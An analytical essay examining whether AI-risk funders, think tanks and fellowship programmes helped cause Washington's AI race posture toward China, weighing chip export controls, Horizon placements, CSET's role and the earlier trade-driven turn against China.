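# Did AI safety advocates cause the US–China AI race, or only join it?

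## The race with China, the AI risk community and what "caused" can mean

Since 2017, officials in Washington have come to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China that the United States must win. Over the same period, a small but well-funded group of researchers, donors and campaigners has warned those officials that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. People disagree about whether these warnings helped cause the race.

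The bluntest accusation comes from the socialist magazine Jacobin. Its *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) charged that longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, had quietly pressed the White House for years to adopt a more aggressive China policy. Other accounts emphasise different causes. Phenomenal World (2025), a journal of political economy, described President Biden as completing an economic-nationalist turn that Donald Trump had begun. On that account, fears about AI explain little. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* put AI companies at the centre, because the Chinese threat helped them win contracts and fend off regulation, but it also assigned a role to think tanks funded by the donors worried about AI.

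### The race posture

"Race posture" here means Washington's stance that it must beat China in AI. It has four parts: describing AI as a race, denying China technology, speeding up AI development at home, and being reluctant to cooperate with China.

Race rhetoric is the easiest to find. The AI Action Plan of 2025, the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, begins with the claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI" (quoted in Transformer). A year later Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

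In practice, denying China technology means export controls. The central rules, issued on 7 October 2022 (the October 2022 controls), cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The limits have since changed. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from renting better chips in data centres abroad.

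Policies to speed up AI development at home include public funding, quick permits for data centres, government purchases of AI and light regulation. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* described the government as the "chief enabler" of American AI firms under both Biden and Trump, and counted regulatory inaction among the government's tools.

Reluctance to cooperate is the part with the most exceptions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Chinese president Xi Jinping asked for coordination on safety. Yet on the same trip the two men agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Two months earlier they had agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, although according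 to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant even then to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

People who back one part of the race with China may oppose another. Nonzero's *The China Chip Rorschach Test* placed supporters of chip restrictions on a spectrum from the AI safety community to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Those camps agree on keeping chips from China but disagree sharply on regulating American companies. David Sacks, Trump's first White House adviser on AI, wanted America to win and to deregulate, but he also argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. So proof that AI risk advocates shaped the chip rules would not show that they contributed to deregulation.

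The main events, most of them as Transformer recounts them, are these:

- **2017:** China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles took notice at once.
- **2018:** Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.
- **2019:** Defense Secretary Mark Esper called on technology companies to work with the military on AI, and cited China's ambitions.
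- **2021:** The National Security Commission on AI, with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt in the chair, asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.
- **October 2022:** The Biden administration issued the October 2022 controls, a month before ChatGPT appeared.
- **2023:** The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI. Biden signed an executive order on safe AI.
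- **2024:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on beating China to superhuman AI. A congressional advisory commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for the same purpose.
- **January 2025:** Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that day.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration published the AI Action Plan.
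- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi, meeting in Washington, agreed on a channel for AI incidents, at a summit that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) otherwise judged to be without major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported.
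- **November 2026:** Washington tightened the chip rules again in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

The best-known public warnings about AI catastrophe date from 2023, so they cannot have caused the October 2022 export controls. If AI safety advocates influenced those controls, they did so through earlier, less public work.

### The AI risk community and its money

The "AI risk community" here means the researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It has no formal membership, but it includes much of longtermism and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money or effort can do the most good.

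The AI risk community's main funder is Coefficient Giving (2025), which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Much of its work is unrelated to AI (malaria vaccines, farm animals, housing), but it began funding AI safety in 2015 and says it "jumpstarted" the field.

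Some of the money went to people close to government. Transformer lists three recipients: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University; RAND, a much older think tank with long ties to the Pentagon; and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) reports that in the spring of 2023 RAND received $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and another $10 million for biosecurity, both to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which gives it a stake in this question. Readers may want to keep that in mind when it assigns most of the responsibility to industry.

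Funding is only one kind of tie, and much of the quarrel comes from treating different ties as equal. They differ in grade:

- **Publicly holding the community's beliefs.** Matheny is a fair example. He researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he worked on technology policy in the Biden White House.
- **Working for a body that the community funds.** An analyst at CSET or a Horizon fellow has this tie, and may be a convinced believer, an ordinary defence specialist or somebody who needed a job in Washington. The word "safety-linked" covers such people and bodies. It describes where they come from or who pays them, and leaves open what they think.
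- **Merely using the community's arguments.** The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. AI risk writers had long argued that such a system would be momentous. One can adopt that thought from them, or reach it alone, and draw the opposite conclusion about what to do.

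Matheny's name recurs in the argument partly because he has more than one kind of tie. In most other cases the evidence is weaker. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) said the October 2022 controls showed every sign of careful direction by CSET, citing as evidence that officials with CSET backgrounds had written about using export rules to hold back Chinese AI. That is good evidence of what those officials wanted, but it does not establish that they wanted it because of the AI risk community's beliefs. A China hawk, someone who favours confronting or containing China for whatever reason, could have written the same things.

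### Three messages to officials

Members of the community have often presented advanced AI to officials as a threat to national security. They have used this "security framing" to give three different warnings: that AI may escape human control, that it may arm terrorists (for instance by helping them make a biological weapon), and that China may get advanced AI first.

Only the message about China directly calls for racing. If the danger is that AI escapes control, a country has reason to fear its own lead as well as a rival's. Rendall and colleagues use loss of control as a reason to avoid a race, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. If the danger is terrorists, the natural remedies are safeguards on AI models and checks on who orders dangerous DNA, which would be worth having even if China had no AI industry. If the danger is China, the remedy is to be ahead of it. Dario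 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made this case when he warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

The other two messages may still lead to racing indirectly. To persuade an official that AI could escape human control, one must first persuade them that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and they may then conclude that America had better own it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a version of this complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that the loudest prophets of doom oversold the technology, made AI companies more powerful than they deserved to be, and left the government believing in AI enough to try to seize it. The mechanism is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence about particular officials, because the companies were also telling Washington that their products would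 change the world.

### A threat to the nation or to humanity

Scholars of international relations call this kind of persuasion "securitization", the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, somebody with standing tells an audience that a danger threatens the survival of something it values (the "referent object"), that time is short and that the usual rules are not enough. If the audience agrees, the government may take steps that it could not have justified before. The theory is about whether the audience accepts the claim, and it applies whether or not the danger is real.

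The referent object, meaning whatever is said to be under threat, is usually a nation, but it can be all of humanity. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar who died in 2023, built a theory on that difference. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract of his dissertation, which asks why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. Sears argued that the great powers have room to agree when their leaders see a danger as a threat to humanity, because it threatens them all. If leaders instead see it as a matter of national survival, they come to view the rival power as the threat and fear it more than the original danger. Sears examined three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the treaty banning biological weapons, and AI since 2014.

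On this account, which view prevails depends on three conditions: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the domestic advocates of each view have over the state, and what political leaders already believe about threats. The lobbying that critics blame on the AI risk community falls under only the second condition. Under this theory, such a community could affect the outcome, but it could also argue for humanity and lose because China was rising or a president already saw a rival.

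Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets, and found that most of the technical and scientific texts described the danger as one to humanity. The Center for AI Safety's statement, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, does not mention a rival country. *Situational Awareness* was an exception, in which Aschenbrenner described China as a threat to the "free world". The official texts differed even more sharply. A report by the National Security Commission on AI mentioned China 696 times, and the study assigned 10.67% of the report's coded passages to militarization and 3.34% to regulation. For Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%.

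The study covers only 25 hand-picked texts, and its word counts measure how people talked in public, which may not match what they did. The Biden administration's 2023 order sounded mild, but the same administration had issued the October 2022 export controls a year earlier. The study also excludes private briefings, where much of the alleged persuasion took place.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also soften Sears's contrast. A government that wants to protect its own citizens from AI-made bioweapons may impose safeguards that protect foreigners too, and several governments may find they share the fear. They point out that states gave up their biological weapons programmes out of national interest and only afterwards negotiated the treaty. On their view, the effect depends less on whom a government means to protect than on how it sees the threat and what it does about it. A national security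 argument about terrorists or runaway AI can therefore lead towards cooperation, while one about losing to China leads away from it. Bessent made both arguments in one interview in November 2026. He praised the agreement with Xi on human involvement in military decisions and, according to AsiaOne, insisted that American laboratories keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

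### What "caused" could mean

The claim that AI risk advocates caused the race posture can mean at least four things.

- **They created it.** The posture began with them, and officials had nothing like it before they arrived. Dates can test this. For race rhetoric the claim is already in difficulty, because Transformer found the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS comparing AI to the space race in 2017.
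- **They were a but-for cause of it.** A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. Others may have contributed, but if one takes the AI risk community out of the story, the posture disappears with it. To test this one has to estimate what hawks, generals and companies would have done by themselves.
- **They changed its timing or content.** Washington would have taken up the contest anyway, but later, or in another form. It might, for example, have gone after Chinese weapons makers and left alone compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The evidence to look for is in the details of the rules and in who argued for them.
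- **They amplified it.** The posture was there already, and they made it louder, more respectable or harder to reverse. This is the weakest claim and the hardest to refute, since almost anybody who repeated the argument in Washington amplified it a little.

These claims are more independent than they look. A group could even create a policy without being a but-for cause of it, if someone else would have created the same policy a month later.

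The but-for test is known to fail when an outcome has several causes, each enough alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. If two alarm clocks ring at seven and wake a sleeper, neither is a but-for cause, because the sleeper would still have woken at seven with either one removed. Yet the clocks did wake the sleeper. If one clock is set to six instead, it becomes a but-for cause of the sleeper being awake at six, but not of being awake by eight, because the other clock would still have rung at seven.

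Several forces may each have been enough to bring about American restrictions on China. If so, what caused the restrictions depends on how specifically one describes them. Many different forces might have led the United States to restrict China's access to AI technology at some point in the 2020s, but a handful of officials could well have been indispensable to the particular limits on chips issued on 7 October 2022. Two people can therefore accept every fact about the October 2022 controls and still disagree about who caused them, because one is thinking of restrictions in general and the other of those particular limits.

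Anyone who replies that Washington would have raced anyway also has to show that China hawks had the power, the arguments and the technical knowledge to produce the policy without help. Showing that the hawks existed is not enough. They may have had all of these for tariffs but fewer of them for rules about the chips that train AI systems.

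## The case that AI risk advocates helped build the race

The accusers, for their part, have to show a route from the AI risk community's money to American policy. In its strongest form their argument has four steps:

1. The community paid for the think tanks and fellowships that gave Washington much of its expertise on AI.
2. Those bodies sent people into government.
3. The people took the community's ideas with them, above all the idea that whoever controls compute can control AI.
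4. The ideas became policy, most visibly in the October 2022 controls.

Few people in Washington understood AI, while the community had money and had spent years thinking about the subject. Officials took advice from the people available, so this account doesn't require anyone to have schemed. This shortage of expertise has lasted. Irwin (2026), reporting for Transformer in October on one congressman's plan to hire an AI specialist, could not find anyone employed directly by a House member to work only on AI.

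### From money to government posts

The first step is hardly in dispute. In a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supplied almost all of CSET's money and had given tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at CSET, RAND, the Center for a New American Security and other think tanks. CSET responded that it alone decides what to research and recommend, and RAND said that strict rules keep funders from influencing its conclusions.

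The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the Horizon Fellowship, is the clearest example of funding used to place people in government. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows. Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or a federal agency, so a senator can take on an AI specialist at no cost to the office.

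By October 2023 more than a dozen Horizon fellows were working in government. Three worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation. A fourth had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a licensing scheme for AI companies. Bordelon also found current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Two years later the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at Defense, Commerce and the White House. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described the placements as lasting one or two years, but their effect may last longer. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile written for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme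 stayed in policy or public service.

Much less is known about the fellows' work on China. The Washington Examiner found two whose profiles, published by Horizon, mention export controls. One had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other was a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, and studied whether controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

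A third case is only suggestive. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office when it and Elizabeth Warren's office were writing letters together about Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

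The dates also give the accusation little support. Horizon began in 2022, so its fellows arrived too late to have had much influence on the October 2022 export controls. They may have helped defend and extend export controls afterwards, which would be amplification.

People often cite Bordelon's article in arguments about the race, but he does not claim that the fellows caused a race with China, in any of the four senses. The critics in the article feared instead that talk of human extinction would crowd out present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Fortune (2023) summarised the story as one of an organisation "covertly wielding influence", although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

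The most detailed lobbying episode in the article even involved a policy that conflicts with racing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, wrote in an email that he had shown a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. The email is good evidence that people in safety-linked institutions brought the community's ideas to Congress. But the proposal would have put legal limits on American companies, while supporters of racing want to speed them up.

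It is harder to establish whether the fellows held the community's beliefs. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Bordelon that the programme does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, however, said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that it did not expect any particular worldview. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. The programme probably attracted people sympathetic to the community's beliefs but did not require applicants to be.

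### The people Jacobin named

Jacob Davis, who wrote both of Jacobin's articles, makes the direct case about the chip controls. He argued there in May 2023 that public documents showed that longtermists had been "key players", and he named the people he meant. Many commentators at the time were crediting the controls to protectionists and China hawks.

Matheny fits this case best. He sat on the National Security Commission on AI, and in September 2020 he urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. He then spent 2021 and 2022 in senior technology and security posts at the White House, where his job would have included advising on such controls. Saif Khan repeatedly argued for chip controls in his writing at CSET, made the same case to the Senate in March 2021, and joined the National Security Council a month later. Carrick Flynn,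 one of Khan's co-authors, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute and later a candidate for Congress, also wrote a CSET brief on export controls in February 2020.

Matheny and Khan publicly argued for a policy and then took jobs where they could promote it, and the administration adopted one much like it. This evidence is circumstantial, but it supports the second and fourth steps of the argument fairly well.

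The other two names are weaker evidence. Kevin Wolf joined CSET as a senior fellow in February 2022 and praised the controls before Congress a year later. But he had run export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, and would surely have had views on the controls even if effective altruism had never existed. His affiliation with CSET doesn't show that he shared the movement's beliefs.

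Eric Schmidt is a doubtful case too. Davis pointed to longtermists' ties to Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, and to Schmidt's remark that "doomsday scenarios" deserve "thoughtful consideration", but many people would agree with that remark. In a report that Davis dates to 2019, the commission Schmidt chaired recommended that America stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. An ordinary wish for American primacy is enough to explain that recommendation.

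Davis also quoted the rule's background summary, which warned that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to analyse battlefields. He thought the language could have come from a CSET paper. It could as easily have come from the Pentagon, since any China hawk would worry about these things and the passage he quoted does not mention AI escaping human control.

This does not rule out the community's influence, because an official who privately feared AGI might still have justified the rule by citing weapons, which would persuade more colleagues. At least one post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, drew a connection early. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* said the new policy had "obvious links to EA" and cited an analyst named Allen, who concluded that the Biden administration "believes the hype about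 the transformative potential of AI".

In the 2023 article, Davis claims that the longtermists changed the content of the policy, crediting them with "strong influence" over what became the chip rules. The article's weaker claim is that the rules at least bore "the stamp of their enthusiastic approval", but approval is not a cause in any of the four senses. By February 2024, the claim had grown into one of creation, though only of the controls, with the charge in Jacobin that CSET had directed them. Neither article settles the but-for question, because other people in Washington may have wanted the controls as well.

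The most direct testimony about influence concerns a later round of rules. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI. He was in a good position to know, but he was praising his staff's work to his staff, and analysis can inform a decision without changing it.

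### Two sources for one policy

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, makes a more careful version of the argument. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he traces the chip controls largely to two sources, only one of which is in the AI risk community.

The first is compute governance, the idea of steering AI development by restricting the hardware it needs. A government can hope to count and withhold advanced chips because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, whereas software can cross a border in seconds. Triolo writes that people working on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) first popularized the idea. He traces it to papers by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute. He also cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage,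 Shahar Avin, Jack Clark (later a co-founder of Anthropic) and others.

The second source is Washington's interest in choke points, technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. Triolo associates this idea with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, China's critics in Congress, and think tanks that supported the government's policy. In a speech in autumn 2022, Sullivan treated advanced computing as a matter of national security, and Triolo regards that link as a precondition for the controls.

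On this account, the two ideas merged in 2021 and 2022. Compute governance had begun as a way to stop anybody, including terrorists, from misusing powerful AI. Its supporters then focused on China, which they saw as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI and might reach AGI first. Former CSET officials at the White House and the Commerce Department advanced the policy and, Triolo says, "heavily influenced" Sullivan's thinking.

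Triolo's claim is about the content of the controls, and it explains why they targeted the chips that companies use to train AI systems. Someone who only wanted to hurt China's economy had dozens of targets to choose from, but a believer in compute governance would have chosen those chips. If the policy needed both hawks and believers in compute governance, the controls would not have taken the form they did if either had been missing, though Triolo does not go that far.

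The link between the two sources is the weak part of this case. Triolo himself says Bostrom seeded the idea only "indirectly", and the case for influence rests mostly on timing. The idea appeared among alignment researchers, and some officials with ties to them later held the right posts. The choke-point idea alone might have led officials to the same chips. An official looking for something China badly needed and could not make would have found advanced semiconductors near the top of the list. Sullivan's speech also named quantum information systems, which fits a general search for choke points better than a specific fear of AGI.

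Triolo also criticizes Anthropic. In 2017 Dario Amodei warned that a race between America and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By March 2025 his company, Anthropic, was asking the US government to keep strict controls on chip exports to China. This is amplification, since the controls were already more than two years old. The criticism applies to both effective altruists and AI companies, because Anthropic took early money from effective altruist donors and is a large AI company with its own commercial interests.

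### Did CSET spread fear of China or correct it?

Jacobin and Triolo both treat CSET as a place from which hawkish ideas reached the government. Members of the community disagree about this. They debated it in November 2024, after the congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI and some of them asked whether they were to blame. The main exchange took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Ben_West's Quick takes*. Several participants used pseudonyms, and most relied on memory or hearsay.

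MichaelDickens thought the commission had ignored the movement, in which most people working on AI safety regard arms races as bad. Habryka was less sure. He had heard that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been "quite hawkish for many years", thought there was about a 50% chance this was true, and invited Matheny and others to clarify their views.

Dicentra, by contrast, recalled that CSET under Matheny was known for being "very anti-escalatory towards China". According to Dicentra, CSET's early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, and effective altruists helped with that work because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. Dicentra conceded that some of the same people supported export controls, whose effect was more ambiguous.

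Habryka thought the export controls settled the matter. He called them "a pretty central example of hawkishness" and said that everything he had read in their favour was about beating China in AI. He gave credit to Helen Toner, who had written against exaggerated views of China and has since become head of CSET (ChinaTalk, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*). Dicentra replied that some supporters of the controls had liked them because they set China back without directly helping America towards AGI.

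The two accounts largely agree about what CSET did. They differ on whether denying China technology counts as racing if one does not also speed up at home. Treating the race posture as four separate parts removes most of this difficulty because, according to both, people at CSET argued against some of the rhetoric and for some of the efforts to deny China technology. These activities may even have supported each other. Research showing that China was behind and dependent on foreign suppliers would reassure officials who feared losing, but it would also suggest to others that export controls might work.

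MichaelDickens looked for direct evidence in the testimonies listed in the commission's report. He found only one organisation close to effective altruism, CSET, which had two entries. He skimmed both and thought they seemed vaguely favourable to racing, but found no clear call for it. That is not enough to establish what CSET believed, but it gives little support to the idea that CSET persuaded the commission to make its proposal.

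Another user, AGB, recalled that "we need to beat China" had been a mainstream view among effective altruists just before ChatGPT appeared. As an example, AGB quoted an August 2022 essay from the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, which asked readers whether they would rather see superintelligence come from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Ben_West remembered the movement differently. The essay shows that the argument was circulating two months before the chip controls, but it was written to explain to the blog's readers why the movement did not fight AI companies harder, not to brief the White House.

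Habryka also thought that most of the hawkish people had become hawkish "after spending a bunch of time in DC", which complicates the accusers' case. In his view, anyone who tells Washington that AI will be enormously powerful, but that there is no hurry to beat China to it, loses a lot of credibility, so people working there came to adopt the local opinion.

If Habryka is right, the third step of the argument has the direction of influence partly backwards, because the hawkishness passed from Washington to the AI risk community. Its members might still have made the hawkishness more precise and respectable, since they knew about compute and the older hawks often did not. Habryka presented his account as his best guess, and testing it would require interviews with the people concerned.

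He nevertheless accepted some responsibility on the community's behalf. In the discussion under Larks (2024), *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, he recalled effective altruists celebrating the export controls as a great success for their policy work. He had thought at the time that the controls would make an arms race worse, and the celebration was one reason he expected such work to do net harm in future. He is claiming that advocates amplified the race, and he has no obvious motive to invent this. The celebrations are weaker evidence, because a movement that depends on donors has an incentive to claim victories in which it played a small part.

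Karthik Tadepalli went further than Habryka and called export controls "a declaration of hostility", sufficient on their own to start an arms race. This argument implicates the AI risk community only if the community also brought about the controls, and Tadepalli's only evidence for that was that they were popular among AI policy people.

Since then the political right has made almost the opposite accusation. An opinion piece by Erwin is titled *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes how Trump officials took up the theme in September 2026. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the country would stay dominant in AI.

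The two accusations are compatible. Somebody who wants to keep chips from China and also to regulate American AI companies will seem like a cold warrior to Jacobin and an obstacle to the Pentagon. But the four-step argument can explain only so much, because whatever the AI risk community contributed in 2022, the Trump officials pursuing AI dominance in 2026 were openly attacking it.

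## The case that Washington would have raced anyway

People who think Washington would have raced without the AI risk community argue that American officials turned against China over trade, spying and military power, and then drew AI into that existing rivalry. The dates lend this view some support, since the turn against China was under way by 2017 and CSET opened only in early 2019.

### The turn against China

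The Trump administration's *National Security Strategy*, published in December 2017, announced the change. It argued that America had supported China's rise for decades in the belief that China would become more liberal, and that this had not happened. It called China and Russia "revisionist powers" and accused "competitors such as China" of stealing American intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

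AI was a small part of the document. It came last in a list of technologies that also included encryption, gene editing and nanotechnology, and one more sentence described its progress as especially fast. The proposed remedies applied to technology in general: closer review of foreign investment, possible limits on foreign science students and more action against theft.

A month later the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office published *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), a report on how Chinese investors were gaining access to American start-ups. These investors had taken part in 10 to 16% of American venture deals between 2015 and 2017. AI was again one of several fields involved, along with others such as robotics, self-driving cars and blockchain. Brown and Singh warned that the government lacked the tools to respond, because the committee that reviews foreign investment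 could examine only deals that gave the investor control, and export controls did not cover investment.

China's AI plan of July 2017 did cause alarm in the United States. Metz's *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent* (2018) reported that American technologists saw the plan as a direct challenge, although American plans from 2016 had apparently prompted it. In December 2017, *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI*, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urged the United States to match the Chinese effort.

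Congress discussed the subject on 9 January 2018, at a House Armed Services Committee hearing published as *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019). Elise Stefanik, the Republican who chaired the hearing, cited China's aim to dominate AI by 2030. Jim Langevin, the senior Democrat, wanted America to keep its superiority in AI, hypersonic weapons, cyber tools and directed energy, but he also warned against alienating the world's scientists. Dean Cheng of the conservative Heritage Foundation described a long struggle for political supremacy. Paul Scharre of CNAS discussed AI, genetics and quantum computing.

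Open Philanthropy has funded researchers at CNAS, so Scharre is not a fully independent witness. But Stefanik and Langevin had both described the threat before any witness spoke, and neither mentioned AI escaping human control.

At this stage there was more alarm than policy. In November 2018 a column published by CNAS (2018) called the American response "frail". The Pentagon had a new AI centre, with $1.75 billion to spend over six years, and Congress had ordered a national commission on AI, but it had not yet been set up. The alarm also went beyond the evidence. In February 2019 Gregory Allen, writing for CNAS (2019), found that American claims about Chinese AI differed greatly from what he believed to be the facts. CSET was only just opening, so it can hardly have caused the exaggeration.

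### From ZTE to SMIC

Meanwhile, the administration acted against individual Chinese companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, from buying American parts because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Trump let ZTE resume buying that summer in return for a $1 billion fine. Later that year, prosecutors charged Fujian Jinhua, a memory chip maker, with stealing trade secrets from its American rival Micron. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* notes that a judge eventually found Fujian Jinhua not guilty.

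Huawei was a much larger target. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive American goods without a licence. Officials cited breaches of sanctions on Iran. According to WIRED, experts believed the officials also feared that Huawei's 5G networks would help Chinese spies and saboteurs around the world.

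The Wire China reported that the administration also pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits on a chip, and no other company makes them. The Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship one to China lapse in 2019.

The Bureau of Industry and Security then added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to its Entity List in December 2020. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cited China's doctrine of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies are expected to support the armed forces, and evidence of links between SMIC and the Chinese arms industry. The Bureau would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a more advanced generation), and would judge all other applications case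 by case.

SMIC was mostly making older chips at the time. A Commerce official therefore called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). So before Biden took office, Washington was already trying to stop SMIC from reaching a level of technology it did not yet have.

WIRED concluded that none of these measures required "visions of advanced AI", because worries about the Chinese military, human rights and unfair trade were enough to justify them. That seems right for ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and Huawei. SMIC is a slightly harder case because CSET's analysts had been publicly arguing for controls on chipmaking equipment since the spring of 2020, but the Bureau did not cite AI among its reasons for listing the company.

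### A rule that reaches foreign factories

The first measures against Huawei did not work well. Allen told The Wire China that there was "a massive gap" between the pain officials had promised and the pain they inflicted. Suppliers argued that goods made abroad were not American exports because they had never been shipped from the United States.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department responded with a new version of an old rule. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Previously its reach depended on how sensitive the goods were and which country they were going to. The version printed in the Federal Register (2020) made the identity of the customer decisive instead. For a Huawei chip it worked like this:

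1. Huawei designs a chip and orders it from a factory outside the United States, such as one run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.
2. The factory cannot make the chip without certain equipment, and that equipment is itself the product of American technology or software.
3. American law therefore treats the finished chip as a product of American technology, even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States.
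4. If the manufacturer knows that the chip is going to Huawei, it must get an American licence before shipping it.

The rule also covered designs that Huawei produced with American software. Almost every advanced chip factory depended on American equipment, so Washington could now control Huawei's supply of advanced chips. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, but officials closed that gap in August.

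Kevin Wolf, the former export official whom Jacobin named among its suspects, told WIRED that the Huawei rule covered goods that had "nothing to do with any AI". He said everybody had expected this use of the rule to be the last. Instead, according to Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, "we started using it like candy". The United States applied the rule to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and to advanced chips for China that October.

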